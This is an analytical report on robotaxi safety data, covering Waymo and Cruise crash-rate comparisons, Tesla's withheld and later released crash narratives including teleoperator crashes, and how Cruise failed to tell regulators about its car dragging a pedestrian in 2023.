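Chen and Shladover, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared crashes of any severity within San Francisco. They got both companies' mileage from state records. The California DMV paid for the study.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
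| Self-driving cars with safety drivers, 2020–2022 | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless, to August 2023 | 0.99 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free-ride permit, to August 2023 | 0.46 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid-ride permit, to August 2023 | 0.27 | 17 | 63.9 |

Cruise's crash rate is again much higher than Waymo's, about four times as high. But the table contains only 0.73 million Cruise miles, and Cruise had announced three million by July 2023. Chen and Shladover took the mileage from reports on passenger service to the California Public Utilities Commission, but worked out the free-ride crashes from NHTSA's file, which covers all driverless driving. If some of those 27 crashes happened on miles that Cruise never reported to the commission, the free-ride rate of 58.6 is too high. The paid-ride rate is just as high and avoids this problem because its crashes and miles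 both come from the commission, but it is based on only 17 crashes.

Secrecy also limited the data available for the human benchmark. Chen and Shladover used Uber's data from 2020, a pandemic year, because Lyft's filing was only 30% complete and both companies heavily redacted their filings the next year. The robotaxi companies had also asked the commission to redact most of what they submitted, and it agreed.

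Cruise published a much more flattering comparison, claiming 65% fewer collisions in its first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers. Its benchmark was one human crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million, which is about four times the Uber rate. A 65% reduction from that leaves about 23 per million, so Cruise would look better than human drivers by its own benchmark but worse by Uber's. Chen and Shladover suspect that the benchmark counted some crashes twice, and note that it used the higher of two available estimates for San Francisco. But the Uber rate of 15.5 per million is likely too low, since drivers probably don't report every scrape.

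### Waymo's latest figures

Waymo's published record has grown more than fivefold since the period the institute studied. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. Waymo compares its crash rates on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas.

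| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

A Waymo's air bags go off whether or not anyone is inside, so the air bag row helps with the problem of empty cars. The reduction in that row matches the reduction in injuries, which suggests that empty seats do not explain most of the difference.

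The 82% for injuries is also almost identical to the institute's 81%, but the two figures are based on quite different crash rates. Waymo's human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and the institute's is 1.49. Waymo corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier. Its rate for its own cars is also higher than the institute's, partly because it counts every reported injury, however minor. Both adjustments to the human rate are reasonable, but without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. Comparing Waymo's rate for its own cars with the institute's lower human rate still gives a reduction of 55%, though that comparison is harsher on Waymo than a fair one would be.

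These choices have a larger effect on the headline number. In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The company calculated this number by multiplying the difference between the two rates by its mileage and assuming one injured person per crash. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the number would be about 510.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if its car may have helped cause them. This keeps the comparison fair, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles, but it means that an untouched robotaxi that makes two other cars collide does not add to Waymo's rate. Waymo also gives no separate figure for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable one. At the human rate in the institute's data, one would expect only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

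### Studies by Waymo's own staff

Waymo's researchers wrote many of the studies of Waymo's safety, including the peer-reviewed papers behind its published figures. Cruise's benchmark is a good reason to be wary of company research, because a company can choose a comparison that favors it and still do the arithmetic correctly.

But outsiders can check most of Waymo's work. The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the report number of each crash it includes. It also publishes its mileage and the human data by small area. A critic who disagrees with Waymo's adjustments can remove them and run the comparison again. Using a different method, the institute found a 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes, compared with 55% in an earlier paper by Waymo's staff.

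The institute was not wholly independent of Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had helped write a checklist for studies of this kind with several of the researchers who worked on Waymo's papers. More importantly, their study relied on Waymo's narratives and mileage.

Insurance claims offer a partial check on the crash counts, because claimants have money at stake and don't depend on Waymo to report anything. A study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. But Waymo took part in that research too. Chen and Shladover criticized an earlier version for estimating how far the insured human drivers had driven, and for combining San Francisco with Phoenix.

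The mileage is harder for an outsider to check, but a small error would not matter much. Waymo's 64 crashes would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles. The company would have had to overstate its mileage threefold, while also reporting some of those miles to California regulators.

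## What Tesla's withheld crash descriptions concealed

Between July 2025 and March 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 17 crashes that the company reported to NHTSA. Each involved a Model Y with a safety monitor aboard. Tesla claimed the crash descriptions were confidential, so the public could read only the reports' coded fields until May 2026, when Tesla filed new versions without that claim.

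### What outsiders made of the coded fields

Early in 2026, Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine crashes up to November and calculated a rate of one every 55,000 miles, using a figure of about 500,000 miles from a chart in Tesla's earnings report. By February the count had reached 14 and the mileage estimate 800,000, or one crash every 57,000 miles. These similar rates rest on inconsistent mileage estimates. The newer estimate included about 700,000 miles through November, as Gioino reported, which would put the first nine crashes at one every 78,000 miles.

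Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, soon repeated the estimate without its qualifications, presenting the 800,000 miles as a distance Tesla had logged. The article ran under a headline about robotaxis crashing four times more than human drivers. Other comparisons put the robotaxis' crash rate at eight or nine times the human rate.

Estimates of how much more often Tesla's robotaxis crashed than human drivers depended on the human crash rate used. Tesla's own safety report gives a human rate of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and the robotaxis crashed four times as often as that. They crashed more than eight times as often if the human rate is one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Electrek acknowledged that counting unreported crashes would bring the human figure closer to one every 200,000 miles.

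The 500,000-mile benchmark counts crashes, not crashed vehicles. Against the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, Tesla's crash rate is about five times as high, down from over eight times. More seriously, the benchmark leaves out contacts that Tesla must report to NHTSA but few people would report to police, such as a damaging scrape against a curb at 2 mph.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles are consistent with an underlying rate of 10 to 29 per million miles, and even 10 is well above the human rate. The significance of the gap depended on whether these were the sort of crashes people report to police, which was hard to judge from the coded fields. The table compares some of the press descriptions with Tesla's narratives.

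| Date | Description from the coded fields | Tesla's narrative |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Collision with an SUV in a construction zone | An SUV crept into the back of the Tesla at a red light |
| July 2025 | Hit a fixed object at 8 mph, causing a minor injury | A teleoperator drove the car over a curb and into a fence |
| September 2025 | Collision with a cyclist | A pedicab clipped the mirror of the stopped Tesla |
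| September 2025 | Rear collision while backing | Another car reversed into the Tesla in a parking lot |
| November 2025 | Right-turn collision | A scooter rider bumped the stopped Tesla from behind and rode off |
| December 2025 or January 2026 | Hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight | Uneven pavement punctured a tire, which touched a curb as the car pulled over |

Gioino had called the last of these "perhaps most damning". (Published lists of the narratives disagree about its month.)

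### What happened in the 17 crashes

*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists the narratives with their report numbers. In six crashes, the Tesla was stopped when someone else hit it. Three drivers hit it from behind, the scooter rider and the pedicab rider each ran into it, and a city bus's bicycle rack scraped its side. In two more crashes, the Tesla was moving slowly. An SUV hit it from behind while the Tesla was moving forward at 2 mph, and a car reversed into it in the parking lot.

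The automated system appears to have made an error in five crashes. It drove into a metal chain at a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch sticking out into a street, and the side of a parked tow truck. It also reversed into an electrical pole and a curb. Teleoperators caused two crashes.

The remaining two cases are harder to classify. One is the punctured tire. In the other, a dog ran in front of the car at an intersection and ran off after the impact. Alvarez groups both with the system's own contacts, bringing that group to seven.

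Electrek correctly concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes. That doesn't clear Tesla, because its teleoperators were driving in two. Other road users caused eight of the crashes.

The narratives also explain some corrections to the coded fields. Tesla's first reports on the fence and chain crashes listed an air bag deployment and a tow, neither of which had happened. The air bag code alone would have made both crashes count as police-reportable in the insurance institute's study. Tesla first listed the 2 mph rear-end collision as property damage only, but later added that the safety monitor had gone to hospital.

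### The crash rate after recoding

Removing the crashes that other people caused would be unfair, because the human benchmark includes crashes in which the driver was hit while stopped at a light. It is better to filter crashes by severity, using the insurance institute's police-reportable test.

Two of the 17 pass fairly clearly because somebody was hurt: the rear-end collision at 2 mph and the teleoperator's crash into the fence. Another six are doubtful: the other three rear-end collisions by cars and trucks, the crashes involving the reversing car and the bus, and a teleoperator's collision with a construction barricade. The other nine are clipped mirrors, curb contacts and similar incidents that few people would report.

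The mileage to the end of March also has to be estimated. If the fleet kept adding about 100,000 miles every six weeks, as it apparently did between the end of November and mid-January, it had driven roughly one million miles by then. The rates below are this report's own rough estimates based on that figure, not published results. The intervals account only for chance variation in the number of crashes.

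| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | 95% interval | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported | 17 | 17 | 10 to 27 | 4.2 times |
| Clear and doubtful | 8 | 8 | 3.5 to 16 | 2 times |
| Clear only | 2 | 2 | 0.2 to 7 | 0.5 times |

Compared with the institute's human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, Tesla's robotaxis could have crashed half as often as human drivers or twice as often. The intervals run from almost no crashes to about four times the human rate. The earlier headlines were much too confident, but the narratives don't show that the cars were safe either, and a safety monitor was there to prevent some crashes. Excluding the two teleoperator crashes to assess the software alone leaves one clear case and five doubtful ones.

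Tesla and Waymo both report small contacts, so comparing them avoids the police-reporting problem. Waymo's unfiltered rate up to the end of 2024 was 7.4 crashes per million miles, less than half of Tesla's 17, although Waymo was then reporting under a broader rule. However, Gioino describes the Tesla mileage as *paid* miles, and in nine of the 17 narratives the car had no passenger. If the mileage total leaves out trips between passengers, Tesla's true crash rate is lower. For example, if half of its driving was unpaid, the rate would be about 8.5, close to Waymo's.

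Only Tesla knows how many miles its cars drove empty. The published narratives let outsiders judge what kind of crashes occurred, but left that mileage almost as uncertain as before.

### The two crashes under remote driving

Worse for Tesla, the narratives also revealed that teleoperators were driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and didn't continue. The safety monitor asked for help, and a teleoperator took over, turned across the street and hit the fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a teleoperator drove into the construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had a passenger.

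Tesla had told lawmakers a few months before the release that its remote operators could drive a car at under 10 mph, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), a TechCrunch article. So the practice was not secret, but the public did not know it had led to crashes. Both operators were driving under 10 mph, so the limit reduced the likely damage but did not prevent the crashes.

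The coded fields for these two crashes were misleading. In both reports, Tesla had marked its automated system as "verified engaged" and had not entered a remote operator in the field for who was driving, so an outsider would naturally have blamed the software. The narratives raise different questions, such as how well a teleoperator can see the road and how often the cars get stuck.

### Tesla's case for secrecy

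Tesla made its best-known argument for withholding crash data in a dispute about its customers' cars. The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act for details of Level 2 crashes, and Tesla opposed the release. In a filing quoted in Electrek's *Tesla admits it would 'suffer financial harm' if its self-driving crash data*, Tesla argued that rivals could count the crashes under each hardware and software version and "draw conclusions as to Tesla's rate of progress". Eddie Gates, Tesla's director for field reliability engineering, added that rivals could learn the strengths and weaknesses of Tesla's features and use that knowledge to improve their own.

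Tesla's argument for secrecy is strongest for software versions. A list of crashes by version, combined with a rough estimate of mileage, might show whether each update was better than the last. The Post's lawyers replied that drivers can look up the version in their own cars. That only partly answers Tesla's argument, because knowing one car's version doesn't tell a driver which versions were running in thousands of crashes.

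The case for secrecy is much weaker for the crash narratives. The 17 robotaxi narratives contain no software versions and nothing about how the system recognizes objects or chooses a path, so a competitor would find little in them to copy. Tesla could also have kept the version field secret while publishing the narratives.

Tesla was right that crash narratives help competitors judge its progress. In September 2025, a Tesla robotaxi hit a metal chain while turning into a parking lot in Austin. In May 2026, another hit a thin metal chain across the entrance while turning into a parking lot in Dallas. Tesla published both narratives, so a rival can see that the company apparently hadn't solved the problem in eight months. Passengers and city officials also have good reason to want this information.

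The judge in the lawsuit mostly agreed with Tesla. Crash narratives and version data were confidential, the judge ruled, because releasing them would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (April 2026). But the judge found that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the third disputed field, on the operational design domain, would cause such harm.

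Tesla released its robotaxi narratives the month after that report. The ruling on Level 2 data had largely favored the company, so the reversal looks voluntary. It also makes the claim of competitive harm harder to believe, at least for ordinary descriptions of who hit whom.

That may not help the Post in court. In a separate case about Tesla records at NHTSA, the plaintiff argued that similar information was already public. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) reports that the court wanted specific public information that duplicated the withheld records. By that standard, 17 accounts of robotaxi crashes would not require the release of the narrative of any crash in a customer's car.

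### The Level 2 reports that remain closed

The file of Level 2 crash reports is far larger and includes deaths. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Lambert, Electrek's editor, found in September that Tesla had blacked out the narrative in 99.9% of them, and the software version and operating domain in nearly all. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota hid almost none of their narratives.

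In almost all of Tesla's reported crashes, outsiders can't tell what the driver-assistance system did. A report can show that Autopilot was on within 30 seconds of a fatal impact without showing whether it steered the car into danger, failed to brake or had already handed control back. Tesla's share of the reports is also a poor measure of how safe its cars are. Lambert thinks its customers probably drive more miles with these systems than any other carmaker's, and Tesla's data links are good at detecting crashes.

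Lambert has been trying to identify the fatal crashes from the remaining fields in each report, which give the city, month, vehicle, road type, speed and time. Lambert converts the time to the local time zone and looks for a matching local news story about a death. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported three more matches. The method recovers some of what Tesla withheld, but it depends on local coverage, and a police statement from the scene may not mention the driving system.

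The secrecy covers more than the standard reports. In December 2025, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked material about 22 reported crashes after the agency requested more data on them (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). Tesla said release would reveal how its vehicles work and transmit data, and how it investigates incidents. Its robotaxis had only nine reported crashes by the end of November, so most of the 22 must have involved other cars. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covered eight more crashes in March. These requests are easier to defend than the blank narratives, because data showing how a system processed a scene could well be commercially sensitive. They also show that NHTSA was getting information that the public did not have.

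In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of them. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which the company said it had fixed. Unlike redaction, late reporting delays the regulator's access to crash information as well as the public's.

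In 2023, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told a House subcommittee that the redactions seemed to cover more than confidential business information, in testimony quoted by the car journalist Noah Washington.

### The robotaxi record since May 2026

Washington's undated article describes all of Tesla's robotaxi narratives as redacted. That description is out of date, though articles like this were still circulating in June. Updated reports keep their numbers in NHTSA's file, so readers can match the restored narratives to the original filings. For example, three of the September 2025 crashes in Alvarez's list have the same report numbers and speeds as the entries in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*. Old downloads of the file still lack the restored narratives.

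Tesla has kept publishing its robotaxi narratives. Four new reports in the summer included a crash in Houston, where a remote operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The narrative in another report describes the Tesla stopping before an SUV reversed into it, but the coded field lists the Tesla as "Backing". Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reported the contradiction. All of these accounts come from Tesla, and the contradiction doesn't show which version is correct, but nobody outside the company could have found it while the narrative was blank.

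According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, in the newsletter Motorhead (2026), the public file by November listed 43 robotaxi crashes up to the end of September. Safety monitors were aboard in 19 of them, and the other 24 involved driverless cars. Tesla had started removing monitors in January, and its driverless fleet had covered nearly two million miles. The driverless cars therefore had about 12 reported crashes per million miles, or one every 83,000 miles. Like the earlier estimates, this rate includes trivial contacts.

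The number of driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August, then fell to six in September. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage. That may be true, but monthly numbers this small can vary a lot by chance.

Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes, and in two of those, only the narrative shows this. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 Waymo and Zoox reports. Waymo has told Senator Markey that it doesn't use remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training.

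Electrek noted that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because the reports cover only crashes. Judging whether remote driving is dangerous would require knowing how many times operators took over without hitting anything, and Tesla doesn't publish that number.

The newest reports also cover the Cybercab, including test versions with a steering wheel and pedals. It had eight reported crashes by mid-November, four in fully autonomous cars and four under human supervision (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Most were minor, including one contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph. A collision with a passenger car at 53 mph looks more serious, and Tesla's report lists the injuries as unknown.

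## What Cruise told regulators after the October 2023 crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

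Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to explain the second movement. When Cruise released the findings, it said the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mapping error kept the software from recognizing that. Exponent attributed the first impact to the Nissan, so Cruise had a good defense for everything up to the first stop. The fault that regulators needed to know about occurred after that stop.

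The fullest account of what Cruise said after the crash is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, were the firm's clients. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. They did not interview any regulators, so their account of Cruise's meetings with regulators is based mainly on the memories and messages of Cruise's own people.

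### The first night

Within minutes, the robotaxi sent Cruise a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the robotaxi dragging her. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi alone, partly because the fire department's statement left out the Nissan. Cruise's leaders could see that the stories were wrong, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". At 12:53 a.m., Cruise issued a press statement about the Nissan's role that did not mention the dragging, which its writers apparently didn't know about yet.

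A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified nobody until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. By then Cruise's director of systems integrity had worked out what happened from other data. At 3:45 a.m. the director told a 77-person internal chat channel that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, and the director replied, "I believe so".

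More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., where the dragging came up. At 6:45 the senior leaders discussed whether to correct the press statement and decided not to. According to one participant, they reasoned that Cruise would lose credibility by editing it. Cruise first met with a government official more than three hours after this discussion.

### What each audience received

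Cruise planned to play the 45-second video for officials and then answer their questions. Employees said the video would "speak for itself". The same engineer shared it in every meeting that day from a home computer with a bad internet connection.

| Audience | Time on October 3 | What Cruise provided | Did it reveal the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | From 12:53 a.m. | A statement, and a 21-second video that ended around the impact | No |
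| Mayor's office | 10:05 a.m. | Full video, with connection problems | Partly: an adviser reportedly saw the car move again but didn't ask about it |
| NHTSA, by video call | 10:30 a.m. | Full video, which froze and never played through | No |
| California DMV and highway patrol | 11:30 a.m. | A video, but the two sides dispute how much of it played | No, according to both agencies |
| Utilities commission, by phone | About 12:30 p.m. | A spoken summary | No |
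| NHTSA, by upload | 1:40 p.m. | Full video file | Yes |
| NHTSA, in writing | 2:37 p.m. | One-day crash report | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m. | Full video, several times, with no connection problems | Yes |

The last meeting shows the plan could work. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and the engineer replayed the video up to half a dozen times. Two of the four Cruise employees present were seeing it for the first time, and they noticed the second movement at once. This supports Cruise's claim that it meant to show regulators the dragging. It also means one employee's internet connection determined whether an agency learned the most important fact about the crash.

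### The call with NHTSA

Before the call, NHTSA emailed Cruise questions, including how the car moved "following impact" and whether the system could tell that somebody was trapped underneath. Cruise's staff still argued later that the agency could have asked about the dragging.

Cruise's team had also prepared an answer about why the car moved after stopping. According to notes from the preparatory meeting, a deputy general counsel called this the "biggest issue candidly". But the video kept freezing, and the engineer paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody gave the prepared answer, and Cruise's team later marked it "[Not discussed]" in its talking points.

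During the call, someone said that a car should never be moved while a person is trapped under it. Cruise's employees disagree about whether their engineer or an NHTSA official said this first. The remark probably referred to the rescue, when emergency workers had told Cruise to keep the car still. Even so, nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had already moved with a person trapped under it.

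### The dispute with the California DMV

The California DMV and the highway patrol say the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown them the complete video several times. A forensic check of the engineer's computer did not establish which account was correct, and one Cruise employee who attended the meeting remembered it the way the DMV did.

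The agenda linked to a 12-second clip, which ended before the robotaxi hit the woman and so doesn't match the DMV's description. The full video would match if it froze after the first stop. Both sides may be honestly describing the same meeting, with Cruise remembering which file it played and the officials remembering what they saw.

Nobody disputes that Cruise failed to mention the dragging aloud. Shortly after the meeting, its deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved", according to software engineer Dan Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. Other employees recalled hearing that a colleague at the meeting felt lucky the DMV hadn't asked.

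Cruise's written summary, which its head of government affairs emailed to the DMV's director about three hours before the meeting, also left out the dragging. Cruise did not file the state's collision form, OL 316, because it had concluded that the form applied only to cars operating under a testing permit, and this car was operating under a permit for commercial service. The DMV said it learned of the car's second movement from another government agency, which a DMV spokesperson identified to CalMatters as NHTSA.

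The public learned on October 6 that the car had dragged the woman, when *Forbes* reported it, citing Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. The magazine had asked Cruise about the dragging the day before, but the company chose not to respond because it feared another round of coverage.

On October 10 the DMV asked Cruise for a fuller video. Three days later, Cruise showed officials a nine-minute compilation that left out the camera angles showing the movement most clearly. The officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

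### The written reports

Under the rules at the time, Cruise had to send NHTSA a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. A paralegal who had not heard that the car had dragged the pedestrian drafted the first report. The deputy general counsel, who had heard about the dragging, and a communications director approved it. Cruise's staff changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging to the report.

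The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the narrative only had to cover the collision, but the firm rejected that reading. A Cruise lawyer later drafted another explanation for a staff meeting, that the report was only meant to notify NHTSA of the crash and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video. The claim about the video was wrong, because it had not played all the way through. Cruise never gave staff the lawyer's explanation.

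For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked three colleagues for updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian. One replied that there were none, meaning only that there was no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there were no updates on the incident either, checked the incident database and told NHTSA that nothing had changed. NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates this report October 11, five days after the *Forbes* article.

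Cruise finally mentioned the dragging in a report on November 3, after General Motors pressed for a fuller account and Cruise's chief legal officer told staff to add it. One of Cruise's lawyers had argued that this addition was unnecessary because an upcoming recall notice would cover the dragging.

NHTSA already had the video almost an hour before Cruise filed the first report, so the omission did not keep the dragging from the agency for long. It may have affected the public record more, because NHTSA publishes the report narratives in its monthly file but not the videos companies send it. A researcher reading Cruise's first two reports would have learned that the car braked hard for a pedestrian hit by another vehicle, but not that it dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later reviewed its other crash reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

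### How 100 people knew and the regulators did not

According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders became fixated on correcting the claim that their car had caused the crash. The correction was accurate and favored Cruise, so staff repeated it to reporters, regulators and congressional offices. The dragging complicated that account, and nobody was responsible for making sure people heard about it.

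The effect was worst with the press. On the first night, before the communications staff knew about the dragging, they drafted a statement for reporters saying the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. They kept using it into the afternoon of October 3, hours after senior members of the team had learned that it was false. CNBC, ABC News and others published versions of it. Cruise dropped the statement only on October 13, when a lawyer objected. The head of communications had argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press", which may be true, but doesn't justify telling reporters something false.

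Cruise was also badly organized. More than 200 people passed through its online "war room", and different employees briefed different agencies. The chief legal officer attended the DMV meeting but reported not knowing about the dragging at the time. Engineers presented a detailed analysis of the second movement to senior leaders at 12:40 p.m., but nobody then called back the agencies Cruise had already briefed. The leaders closed the war room that evening and never gathered the teams to compare what each agency had seen and asked.

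The delay may also have put people at risk. At the 12:40 meeting, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. They may have been right about how rare it was, but the DMV, which could have overruled them, didn't know there was anything to fix. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on San Francisco's streets for another three weeks.

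### Did Cruise intend to deceive?

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA and played it for city officials on the same day. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to give the video to other agencies that might pass it on, as NHTSA did. The firm knew about the employees who felt relieved after the meeting that the DMV hadn't noticed, but did not consider their relief proof that Cruise had planned to hide the dragging.

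In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced the settlement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, run a safety compliance program and report on it every year. In return, prosecutors put the case on hold for three years.

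The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the criminal charge concerned the written report, whereas Quinn Emanuel's defense of Cruise is mostly about the briefings and the video. Prosecutors accepted that Cruise had tried to show NHTSA the dragging and that technical problems had prevented it from doing so. They also had evidence the law firm had not reviewed, since the firm described its work as unfinished and Cruise later made witnesses available to the government.

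But the admission has weaknesses as evidence too. Cruise negotiated it to avoid prosecution, so no trial tested intent, and the announcement describes no charge against any individual. Most plausibly, nobody planned to conceal the dragging, but some people realized that regulators had missed it and didn't correct them. In the morning, a senior lawyer identified the dragging as the biggest issue, and then approved a report that left it out.

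Luu argues that Cruise's behavior would be normal at a large technology company, and perhaps more open than usual. In safety-critical industries, people expect a company to volunteer bad news. If Luu is right, Cruise's staff may have thought they were being quite forthcoming. Some clearly did, and when NHTSA told them it was opening an investigation, they complained that they had always provided whatever the agency asked for.

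### The consequences

| Date | Consequence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation into Cruise's cars around pedestrians | The crash and three other incidents |
| October 24, 2023 | California DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits, and the utilities commission suspends its passenger service | The crash and the omission |
| November 2, 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 vehicles | The crash |
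| December 2023 | Nine people leave over the response to the crash, and Cruise cuts 24% of its workforce | The omission for the nine; the shutdown for the wider cuts |
| Reported by June 2024 | $8 million settlement with the pedestrian | The crash |
| June 2024 | $112,500 penalty from the utilities commission | The omission |
| September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA | The omission |
| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | The omission |
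| December 10, 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxis | Mainly money |

The utilities commission fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered to pay $75,000 (Fortune, 2024). Cruise says it offered to show the commission's analyst the video on October 3, and its internal messages give this some support, but the analyst denied it in a sworn statement. The commission received the video on October 19. SFist (2024) reported that the commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, and reported the settlement with the pedestrian.

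As an unusual condition of its penalty, NHTSA required Cruise to report every 90 days, for at least two years, how many miles its cars had driven in each ZIP code and whether anyone was aboard to supervise. NHTSA has declined to require this kind of mileage data from every company. Outsiders needed it to calculate Cruise's crash rate, but Cruise did not have to publish it. General Motors ended the robotaxi program less than three months after the penalty.

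### The crash, the omission and the money

The recall would almost certainly have happened even if Cruise had been completely candid, because it fixed the fault that made the car move. The $8 million settlement was also about the crash. The three government penalties were for the omission and totaled about $2.1 million.

The permit suspension hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did. It is also the hardest consequence to attribute to a single cause, because the DMV gave separate grounds for it, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The safety concerns might have been enough by themselves. In August the DMV had already made Cruise halve its fleet of 300 cars while the agency investigated other incidents, and Cruise's cars seem to have crashed more often than Waymo's.

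The omission seems to have mattered too. At a meeting on October 16, eight days before the suspension, officials accused Cruise of misleading them. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain why it hadn't shared the complete video at first. If Cruise had been candid, it might still have lost its permits, but it would have had a better chance of negotiating a shorter pause or a smaller fleet. Instead, it shut down its driverless service nationwide within days of the suspension.

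General Motors gave financial reasons for ending the program, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market (Reuters, *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024). Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million (Silicon UK, *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*). General Motors expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving (S&P Global, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*), which is more per day than all three government penalties combined.

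The suspension probably made those losses harder to justify. Cruise lost its California robotaxi business while Waymo was expanding, so the competition that General Motors cited was partly a result of Cruise's shutdown. But Cruise was already losing huge sums before the crash, and General Motors might have given up on it even if Cruise had told every regulator about the dragging the morning after the crash.

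## Quiet testing with and without a reporting duty: Uber and Apple

Cruise left the dragging out of reports it had to file. A few years earlier, Uber had tested self-driving cars in Arizona, where it had to file no reports. Apple said almost nothing publicly about its own car project, but it tested in California, where the law required it to report its mileage, collisions and disengagements. The public ended up with more figures on Apple's testing than on Uber's in Arizona, although Arizona's governor had welcomed Uber in front of television cameras.

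### Uber arrives in Arizona twice

In August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order allowing companies to test self-driving cars on Arizona's roads. Someone had to be able to direct the car if necessary, either from inside it or remotely. Companies needed no permit and did not have to report on their tests.

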